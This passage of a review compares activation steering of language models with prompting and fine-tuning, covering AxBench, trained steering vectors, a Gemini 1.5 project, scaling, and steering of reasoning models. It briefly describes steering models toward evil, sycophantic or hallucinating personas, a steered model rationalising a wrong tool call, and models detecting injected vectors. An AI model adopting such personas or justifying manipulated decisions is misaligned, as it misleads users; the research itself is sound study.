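Steering saves almost no computation when a service begins every conversation with the same instruction, because the service can process the instruction once and store the result. Steering then mainly saves memory. At 16 bits per number, Llama 2 7B stores about half a megabyte for each token, so a 100-token instruction occupies about 52 megabytes, which simultaneous conversations can share. The model also has to attend to those tokens whenever it writes a new one, which takes little computation for a short instruction but more for a prompt of many pages.

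But making the vector also uses tokens. For example, 300 pairs of contrasting texts, at 100 tokens per text, come to 60,000 tokens. Testing three layers at five strengths, with 50 answers of 300 tokens for each combination, adds 225,000. If every conversation then saves 100 tokens, the savings match the tokens used after 2,850 conversations, provided that the service does not store its instructions and that 50 answers per combination were enough. Instructions need testing too, so the figure may be lower. A busy chatbot could reach that number within hours, but someone who wants a single cheerful email would not recover the tokens spent on the vector.

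Steering thus has a cost advantage mainly when a company runs its own model and wants the same behaviour in a very large number of conversations, especially if describing that behaviour would take a long prompt. Even then, the saving is worthwhile only if the vector works about as well as the prompt it replaces.

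## Steering measured against prompting and fine-tuning

Until 2025, most tests of steering compared a few methods on small tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on how well they could work a given concept into a model's answers without making the answers worse. Prompting did best by a wide margin. Later steering methods have closed most of the gap, and outperformed prompting in some tests, mainly by training the intervention instead of averaging activations.

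### How AxBench scores an answer

The benchmark, AxBench, uses two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose two layers in each model and drew 500 concepts for each layer from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features. Each feature has a short description, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or programming code with syntax errors.

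For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Most steering vectors came from both sets, while fine-tuning used only the 72 answers that included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the group put this instruction before the user's request. The group then tested each method on ten everyday requests per concept. For steering, it tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the requests, and reported that strength's score on the other five.

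A language model acted as judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it dealt with the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

In one example from their own run of the benchmark, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) steered Gemma-2-9B with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so the score, which is the harmonic mean of the three, is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

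If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so an answer with marks of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0 even though its ordinary average is 1.33. This happened when a feature for China led the model to answer a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. A method therefore can't do well on AxBench by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the user.

### The results of January 2025

The table gives averages over both models and both layers. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each method distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. It shows the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

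| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations in a few dimensions) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference of means, the averaging method used to make most steering vectors, was the best detector, though its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. It was much worse at steering. The contrast was even greater for the probe, which detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than a sparse-autoencoder feature. Bhalla and colleagues had also found that probes which recognised every sentence about a topic steered poorly. A detector can use anything that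 correlates with the concept, even if changing it wouldn't change what the model writes.

The ReFT-r1 results show how much steering performance depends on the choice of vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained the vector by adding it while the model processed example answers and adjusting it to make those answers more probable. They also trained it to detect the concept. At inference, ReFT-r1 uses the same operation as difference of means, h + αv, yet it scored more than twice as high. Much of the weakness of averaged vectors therefore came from the averaging, and adding a vector at one layer can achieve more than their scores suggested.

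In AxBench, prompting did better than steering but still scored less than half the maximum. Either the instructions often failed, the judge was strict, or both. The result therefore doesn't show that these small models did the task well when prompted.

### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

The features may have scored poorly because their descriptions were wrong. Wu, Arora and colleagues noted that the automated process that wrote the descriptions is biased towards concepts tied to single words and misses more abstract ones. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to any team sport, strengthening it will score poorly on baseball.

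Jørgensen and Hansen therefore relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it, and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the best-matching pairs of feature and tag. Then they set each chosen feature to a fixed level and scored the model's answers as in AxBench.

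With the labels from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, which was roughly 0.6 on the 9B model. The original features had scored 0.14 to 0.19 in that benchmark. The new scores were still far below prompting, which had scored about 1.07 on the same model and did better with the new labels, probably because the topics were simpler. LoRA might have improved with the new labels too, but it was scored only on the old concepts, so the comparison with LoRA favours the features.

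The same method failed on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model. They consider it more useful in research, where it can confirm what a feature represents, than in production.

The judge also made mistakes. Steered with a feature for cavalry, the model began to explain that "the horse is ready to eat", and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A feature for training filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and also got 0. Such mistakes may lower steering's scores more than prompting's, because a feature often brings up a related word while a prompt contains the concept's name. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher marks than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

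Errors of this kind can't account for the whole gap, because prompting also beat steering on a test with right answers. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) took 46 round objects, from fruit to balls, and asked models which of two was more like a third, judging either by size or by kind (plant or artefact). They either stated the criterion in the prompt or asked a neutral question and steered the model towards the criterion. Prompting was more accurate than steering with difference of means, sparse autoencoders or vectors taken from worked examples, for both criteria and in all three models.

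They also used the answers to map which objects the models treated as similar, and compared these maps with ones made from people's answers. When objects were compared by kind, prompted models were closer to people than steered ones. In Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with people's maps was 0.82 with a prompt and 0.66 with difference-of-means steering. When objects were compared by size, prompting had no reliable advantage, so a prompt that gets more answers right doesn't necessarily make a model organise objects as people do.

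### Training vectors on pairs of answers

ReFT-r1 learned by imitating text that contained the concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues instead trained on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. BiPO had also used pairs, but it tends to keep the steered model close to the original, and researchers had found it less effective on large production models. Wu, Yu and colleagues argued that keeping the models close was a mistake, because steering often aims for output the original model is very unlikely to produce, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

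Their method, RePS, makes this quantity as large as possible:

Δ = (β/n₊) log p(y₊) − (1/n₋) log p(y₋)

Here y₊ is the answer with the concept and y₋ the one without it, n₊ and n₋ are their lengths in tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each answer while the vector is added. Dividing by length stops long answers from dominating. The weight β is never below 1, and it grows when the unsteered model gives a much lower probability to the answer with the concept than to the other, so the most unnatural requests get the largest weight. Varying the steering strength at random during training made training more stable.

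*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists scores for the concepts from layer 20. Difference of means scored 0.178 on the 2B model and 0.322 on the 9B model, a single RePS vector scored 0.606 and 0.892, and prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. RePS thus closed most of the gap between difference of means and prompting, using 72 pairs of answers per concept.

HyperSteer, another method from 2025, scored slightly higher than prompting, at 0.742 and 1.091. It trains a second network to produce the intervention from the user's request and a written steering instruction. Developers can describe a new concept in text, as StyleCLIP allowed for StyleGAN, without collecting examples of it.

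### Imitating what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte started from the observation that a prompt also works by changing activations. To measure the change, they had a model write an answer with a steering instruction in its prompt, for example to flatter the user. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

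where hᵢ is the activation at token i of the answer. The size of Δᵢ varied greatly from token to token. It was large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become either more or less flattering, and close to zero at many other tokens. A standard steering vector is equally long at every token.

Their replacement lets the activation determine the strength:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

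As before, v is the direction and α is an overall strength that the developer sets. The vector w and the number b come from training and together work like a small probe. If w·h + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, then with α = 1, steering adds 3v at the first token and nothing at the second.

In the main version, training adjusts v, w and b to minimize the squared error between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. Another version maximizes the probability of the prompted answer instead of matching activations. For most tests, Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on answers in which the prompt had worked, so the steering could in principle be more reliable than the prompt. They applied the formula at either one layer or all layers.

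| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed strength, trained to imitate, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Strength set at each token, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Fixed strength, trained to imitate, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Strength set at each token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The last version of the method beat prompting on both models by including the concept more fully, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

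Varying the strength by token was the paper's main idea, but it explains only part of the improvement. On the 9B model, it made no difference at a single layer and added 0.067 at all layers. Replacing the averaged vector with a trained one of fixed strength added 0.581, and applying such vectors at all layers added another 0.150. One explanation Heyman and Vandeputte offer is that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the relevant tokens.

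They also steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and compared the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Their best method for imitating prompts scored 92.5 out of 100 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 91.5 for prompting, 96.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 95.7, and 83.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6. Difference of means at one layer scored no more than 35 on any model.

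### Formatting rules, and steering on top of a prompt

Prompting did better than steering on some formatting rules. IFEval is a set of requests with rules that a program can check, such as writing the answer in a given number of sections. Heyman and Vandeputte removed the rule from the prompt and tried to enforce it by steering alone, then combined steering with the written rule. The table gives the percentage of rules followed. The steering rows show the best of several variants for each model, which makes steering look somewhat better than it is.

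| | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rule nor steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Steering alone | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Written rule alone | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Both | 89.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Prompting clearly did best on the largest model. Some of the rules include a number, such as "Include two sections", and a single vector for "several sections" can't specify that number. With these rules excluded, the best all-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models. For other rules, training barely reduced the error in imitating the prompt, which suggests that the prompt's effect didn't lie along a single direction.

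Steering and prompting together did better than either alone on all four models. The combination barely reduced coherence on Gemma-2-9B, but on Mistral-7B it lowered the coherence score from 81.5 to 75.5. A developer can therefore use a steering vector to reinforce a rule already in the prompt.

Reinforcing an instruction doesn't require a steering direction for it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the attention keys of the instruction's tokens by a number greater than 1, which changes how strongly later tokens attend to them. Too much reinforcement makes a model follow the format but neglect the task. In their tests on maths problems with a required format, a model steered with an earlier method of this kind followed the format 99.2% of the time, but its correct answers fell from 82.7% to 48.1%.

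Kang and Kim avoid this by checking each new token. If i is the unsteered model's first choice and j the steered model's, they accept j only if

p(j) ≥ β · p(i)

where p is the unsteered model's probability and β a threshold between 0 and 1. Otherwise they steer fewer layers and try again. This kept correct answers at 86.9% on the maths problems and raised the share of IFEval prompts that the model followed fully from 73.5% to 78.8%. The method has nothing to strengthen unless someone has written an instruction, so it improves prompting and can't replace it.

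### From 2 billion to 9 billion parameters

If prompting improves faster than steering as models grow, results from small models will overstate how well steering compares with prompting on large ones. In one AxBench comparison, using concepts from layer 20, the score for prompting rose from 0.731 on the 2B model to 1.075 on the 9B model, while the score for steering with difference of means rose from 0.178 to 0.322. The gap between them grew from 0.553 to 0.753.

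Layer 20 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, so layer 10 of the smaller model is a closer match. Difference of means scored 0.297 there, so it hardly improved with size, and its gap with prompting grew even more, from 0.401 to 0.753.

Most trained methods scored higher on the large model than on the small one. RePS vectors rose from 0.606 to 0.892, and the all-layer imitation of prompts rose from 0.871 to 1.120, but the imitation's lead over prompting shrank from 0.140 to 0.045. The gain for RePS may come partly from the change in relative depth, since ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of the small model and 0.630 at layer 20 of the large one. LoRA fell slightly, from 0.641 to 0.602 on the concepts from layer 20.

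The comparison is good evidence that averaged vectors fell behind, but it doesn't settle whether trained vectors will too. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

### Results from late 2026

Averaging has improved as well. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter an averaged vector instead of training one. They take the mean activation for the target concept, μₜ, and subtract the mean over all the concepts in the set, μ. Then they remove the parts that lie along directions in which the other concepts vary as much as the target:

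v = P(μₜ − μ)

The matrix P keeps only the directions along which the target concept's activations vary widely and the other concepts' activations do not. A standard eigenvector calculation gives P, and the method still produces one vector at one layer.

The filter deals with a form of entanglement. In one test, the group deliberately drew about 90% of a concept's examples from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed mostly towards the topic, so its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector still scored 0.543.

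The results on Gemma-2-9B depend heavily on the task:

| Method | AxBench (0 to 2) | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Filtered vector | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting kept its lead on AxBench, but even the plain averaged vector beat it on the other tasks. The prompt was a weak baseline, a short instruction of the form "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", while Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering separately for each concept. On truthfulness, the prompt made the model worse than no prompt at all, and anyone who needed it to work would have rewritten it.

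Most steering methods add the vector at every new token, whereas a prompt acts only at the start. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few, and then let the model continue without steering.

Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason why so little can be enough. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads from earlier tokens. Suppose one existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum, with a combined weight of 4. Steering can produce the same output by giving the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 5. Zhu and Zhu proved that a suitable vector exists under mild conditions, but only for one head at one layer, with everything else held fixed. The match gets worse as the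 model moves on to other tokens, and longer prompts are harder to match.

In Zhu and Zhu's experiments on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, steering one to five tokens often kept most of the effect of steering them all and lowered scores on general knowledge and mathematics less. Prompting worked well for controlling sentiment and politeness and for getting models to put the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Steering worked better than prompting for making models refuse harmful requests and write the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that these models already tend to box their answers, which makes it easier to prompt them for a box than for plain text.

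*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) reports that a trained "shift adapter" scored close to fine-tuning on the 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, at 0.867 against 0.914 for LoRA. The test used shorter answers and different requests from the original, so these scores can't be compared with the prompting scores above.

### Whether the winners are still simple directions

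The methods that beat prompting on AxBench are more complicated than subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". On Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, the all-layer imitation learns a direction, a probe of the same size and one extra number at each of 42 layers. This adds up to about 301,000 numbers per concept, far fewer than the model's 9 billion parameters but far more than the 3,584 in a single vector. At each layer, the intervention still moves the activation along one fixed line, and only the distance depends on the token.

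LoReFT is further from the original idea. In AxBench, it appears among the fine-tuning methods, although it leaves the weights alone and changes activations:

h′ = h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ

W₁ and W₂ are small trained matrices and b is a trained vector. The formula replaces the activation's content in a few dimensions with values computed from the activation itself, so the change can point in a different direction for every input. HyperSteer goes further and computes a new intervention for each request. If only a fixed vector counts as steering, neither method is steering, and their scores are weak evidence of how useful directions are.

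Fixed vectors at a single layer have reached a score of about 0.9 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 1.07 for prompting. That is much better than AxBench first suggested, but these vectors must be trained on example answers, and the imitation methods also start from a prompt. Someone who already has a working prompt can use it instead of a vector, unless the vector saves enough tokens or is meant to reinforce the prompt.

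### What a list of named concepts leaves out

Every concept in AxBench comes with a description, which is what someone needs to write a prompt. This excludes styles that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. The benchmark therefore tests steering on the tasks where prompting should be strongest, and its ranking may not hold on other tasks.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also rejects AxBench's list of concepts as unsuitable for its experiments. It instead uses 150 concepts at three levels: formatting, style of argument, and persona and topic. AxBench also does little to detect side effects because, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out, the benchmark checks only whether the answer is fluent and follows the request.

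A fairer test for hard-to-describe behaviour would give steering and prompting the same examples and no description. The averaging recipe would work as before, because it never uses the concept's name. The prompt writer would have to work out what the examples had in common, or paste them into the prompt and let the model infer it.

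## What happens to steering when a model follows instructions better

The last possible cause of the decline is better instruction-following. We can't isolate its effect from the history of image editing because instruction-trained editors arrived together with new generators. With language models, researchers can run the same steering experiment before and after an update that improves instruction-following. A team at Google DeepMind ended up doing this when an update to Gemini 1.5 arrived partway through their project.

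### Gemini 1.5 before and after an update

Turner, who had earlier steered GPT-2-XL, and Mark Kurzeja published the results in 2025. The team had hoped that steering would raise a model's scores more than fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt could. They also expected a vector to need fewer trained parameters and fewer examples than LoRA. Because a vector is quick to make and test, they thought developers could use one to respond quickly to a new failure, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safety training.

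Averaged contrast vectors had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that the method did not transfer to Gemini 1.5. So the team trained its vectors with BiPO, which it called BiDPO, on pairs of right and wrong answers to 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Ordinary preference optimisation, which trains the vector to work in only one direction, did about as well. When testing vectors during training, the team scaled them to about 5% of the average length of the residual stream, which is far weaker steering than the anger vector applied to GPT-2-XL.

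A steering vector has one number for each dimension of the residual stream. LoRA adds two narrow matrices for every weight matrix it changes. For a square matrix of width d, these contain 2rd numbers, where r is the rank. For a model with 50 layers, the team estimated that a LoRA of a common size has about 12,800 times as many numbers as a vector. The team's own tests used a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. At that rank, a LoRA that changed one square matrix in each of the 50 layers would have 100 times as many numbers as the vector.

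The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter of the two models the team steered.

| Method | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 74.6% | 75% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| 256 solved examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On the first version, the vector gained 16 points, compared with 4 for the examples in the prompt and 17.8 for LoRA. One training step on one question gained more than 10 points and lowered the score on the MMLU exam by about 1 point. When Flash answered in its own words, a larger Gemini model rated the steered answer better 56.6% of the time. A client inside Google also strongly preferred steered outputs to those from a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

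The vector worked as well on the second version of Flash as on the first, raising the score by 17.6 points. But putting examples in the prompt now raised it by about 20 points instead of 4. The update had made Flash much better at using what was in its prompt rather than simply teaching it the answers, since its score without either had hardly changed.

Most of the other promising results also reversed. When the team made the client a new vector for the new model, the client now strongly preferred the system-prompted outputs. In blind ratings, steering slightly worsened the answers Flash wrote in its own words. Training on a single question no longer produced a significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. Steering had therefore also lost its expected advantage of needing little data, and the team ended the project.

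### How far to trust the Gemini result

On the second version, steering scored 92.6% and prompting 95%, a near tie, since the difference is about six of the 256 questions. The prompting score's rise from 78.8% to 95% is about 41 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The test questions were a bigger problem. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that TruthfulQA was a poor multiple-choice test and that the vector might have captured simple patterns in its answers instead of truthfulness. The 256 examples in the prompt could have revealed the same patterns. In an early result, the vector also appeared to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, but this was an error because the team had reversed the labels.

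The first version of Gemini 1.5 also learned unusually little from examples, so steering's early lead over prompting may have come from a weakness in that one model, which the update fixed.

The TruthfulQA scores measure how well the model learns from 256 solved examples, not how well it follows written instructions. The team found the second version better at both, but the evidence about instructions is that one client, with one use, changed its mind. A prompt with 256 examples is also very long, so the vector might still have achieved nearly the same score with less compute.

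Turner called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, a more sceptical researcher, with predicting it better than he had. Turner still expected steering to have targeted uses.

### Whether vectors weaken in larger models

Steering can fall behind because prompting improves, as happened with Gemini, or because the vectors themselves lose their effect. The best-known evidence for weakening vectors comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, which fits a curve to the largest effect that an averaged refusal vector had in each of three models:

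y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three points closely whatever the true relationship. The paper suggests that the additional computation in larger models "drowns out" the vector, but the experiments did not include larger steering strengths, which might have restored the effect.

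*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports instead that newer and larger models are more steerable. The study, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026, covers 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

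*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also reports that steerability increases with size, though in small models. In the Pythia family, 5 of 23 concepts were steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion, with no improvement after 2.8 billion. Differences unrelated to size may matter as much. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of adjusting a model's internal computations on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement or got worse.

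Turner's group never found a vector that made GPT-2-XL write French. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), however, vectors switch the output language in models from four families, including Qwen 3.5-27B, though the best layers for steering vary by model.

Model size is no longer much of a practical barrier to steering either. On the podcast Latent Space in early 2026, Goodfire staff discussed steering a trillion-parameter model in real time. In May, Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* described a program with built-in steering that runs this capable open model on a local machine.

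### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. That reasoning can strengthen a steering vector's effect, but it also gives the model many chances to notice a mistake and may help it overcome the effect.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered a model's decision whether to call a tool, such as a search function. Their vector was the difference between mean activations with and without a tool call, taken just before the first word of reasoning. At their highest strength, adding the vector made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases where it otherwise would not have. The figure was 29% with reasoning switched off, and vectors for an unrelated decision had no effect.

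The model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, whereas with steering it concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

Steering vectors can also change how a model reasons. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes vectors that make two distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 backtrack or express uncertainty more or less often. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a direction for confidence also affects how likely a model is to write a word like "Wait" after proposing an answer.

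Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested whether such an effect survives in much larger models. He used a pair of networks trained on Qwen3-1.7B, one of which describes an activation in words while the other turns a description back into an activation. At 35 points where the model was about to doubt its work, he edited the description so that it predicted a continuation of the solution instead. He then converted both descriptions back into activations and averaged the differences into one direction, N. During reasoning, his program adds N at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

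h′ = h + α‖h‖N

With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. Vitenko used a linear map, fitted on activations from the same texts in both models, to transfer N to each larger Qwen3 model, and tuned α for each one.

| Model | Tokens saved, school maths | Accuracy change, school maths | Accuracy change, competition maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
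| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The saving did not shrink, even though the largest model has about 138 times as many parameters as the smallest. The linear map also means that developers may not always have to make a new model's vector from scratch, at least within one model family.

Harder problems need more of the checks that N suppresses, which may explain why accuracy falls on them. Vitenko trained a probe that could often predict when a useful check was coming, but switching the steering off at those points preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random. Even on easy problems, where the method does best, he writes that it "gains little over a concision prompt". A prompt also worked almost as well as the vector in the Gemini case.

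Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two oddities in steering the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Steering failed when it started at the first token of the reasoning, and worked only when it started after a standard opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some features, steering too strongly brought back the model's original behaviour, and increasing the strength further made the text incoherent. These were early observations from 2025, and Goodfire had not studied them systematically.

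### Models that recover from a vector

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery more carefully. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

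While being steered, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself in 3.8% of its answers with words like "wait, that's not right" and then did better, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, no such interruptions occurred in 7,892 trials. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised the rate of these self-corrections to 14.8%, so a written instruction can make a model harder to steer.

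Off-topic text alone can prompt the model to restart its answer, even if the model cannot detect the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. But this does not fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic after restarting. Its continuations scored 54.5 for relevance after a restart it generated itself, compared with 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length supplied by the researchers.

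Only one of the five models recovered at a notable rate, and McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether its size, architecture or training was responsible. Even that model restarted successfully in only 4% of its answers. The true recovery rate may be higher, because their measure misses recoveries that the model doesn't announce. On the other hand, steering with a feature about body positions creates an obvious mistake to correct in an answer about probability, while steering toward a warmer tone would not.

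Some models can also detect an added vector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models told in the prompt that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations sometimes reported one and named the concept before it had affected their text. A model that can detect a vector can still be affected by it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B gave less coherent answers as the injected vector grew stronger.

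A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a small test of whether larger models have a narrower range of steering strengths that work without ruining the text. The vector was "owl" minus "hawk", and the question was what kind of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). Smaller Gemma 3 models could be pushed into answering "owl", while the larger ones became incoherent first. Commenters objected that this was the simplest form of steering and suggested using more layers. The poster suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly. If so, the result may not apply to tone or style.

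### One episode or a trend

The evidence does not suggest that vectors generally weaken in larger or newer models. Averaged refusal vectors lost much of their effect in Llama 2, but Vitenko's direction kept its effect in models of up to 235 billion parameters, and steering became easier in the largest survey of concepts.

Few experiments compare prompting and steering in large models, so it is harder to say whether prompting generally pulls ahead as models improve. *AxBench* found that the gap widened for averaged vectors, but tested only two small models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without causing more side effects. *HyperSteer* (2025) covers only the 2B model, and warns that larger models learn better from their prompts.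 By contrast, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* reports that steering can improve a model's abilities more than standard prompting does, though a standard prompt may not be the best prompt.

Gemini is therefore one well-documented case, and its first version may have been unusually poor at using its prompt. But prompting could easily catch up in other models for the same reason. Developers train each new model to use its prompt better because every user benefits, and they have much less reason to train it to respond well to added vectors. Steering can lose its advantage without getting worse, at least for behaviour that someone can describe or show in a prompt.

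## Jobs that a written instruction does badly

A prompt can convey only what someone can describe or show, and it works only if the model acts on it. Directions remain useful where either condition fails. In image models, they control how strong a change is. In language models, researchers use them to test a model that may recognise that it is being tested, to track and shape its character, and to find out whether something inside it causes a behaviour.

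### How much older

The word "older" tells an image model which way to change a face but not how far. A user can try "slightly older" or "much older", but in a text-to-image model a new wording often changes the rest of the picture too. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, gave diffusion models a slider for each attribute instead. A concept slider is a LoRA whose strength the user can set:

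W = W₀ + αΔW

Here W₀ stands for the model's original weights, ΔW for the small trained addition and α for the position of the slider. To make a slider for age, the group combined the noise that the model predicts under three prompts:

target = ε(person) + η[ε(old person) − ε(young person)]

where ε is the predicted noise and η a fixed strength. They trained ΔW until the model made this prediction from the prompt "person" alone. The direction comes from a pair of contrasting prompts, as in activation addition, but it ends up in the weights. Afterwards α can take any value without further training, and negative values make the person younger.

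An age slider made from one pair of prompts often changed people's race or gender as well. The group therefore added up the differences from several versions of the pair, each naming a different race. As a result, their measure of how often an age edit changed race or gender fell from 0.36 to 0.10.

They compared the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by reusing attention maps. The age slider raised CLIP's score for the requested change by 3.93, against 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, and altered the rest of the picture less. For "rusty", both methods changed the score about equally, but the slider altered the picture about a third as much. The test was somewhat unfair to Prompt-to-Prompt because they used it only to add a word such as "old", when it can also scale a word's effect up or down, which is closer to what a slider does.

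Sliders can also capture changes that are hard to describe. For eye size, the group trained a slider on pairs of pictures, so that a negative setting produced the look of the first picture and a positive setting produced the look of the second. Moving the slider along its range enlarged the eyes to as much as 2.75 times their original area. The group also took three StyleGAN style channels, which controlled the cheekbones, the width of one side of the face and the distance between the eyes, and changed one channel at a time to generate pairs of faces. Training sliders on those pairs transferred the edits from a GAN to a diffusion model, the kind of model that had replaced GANs.

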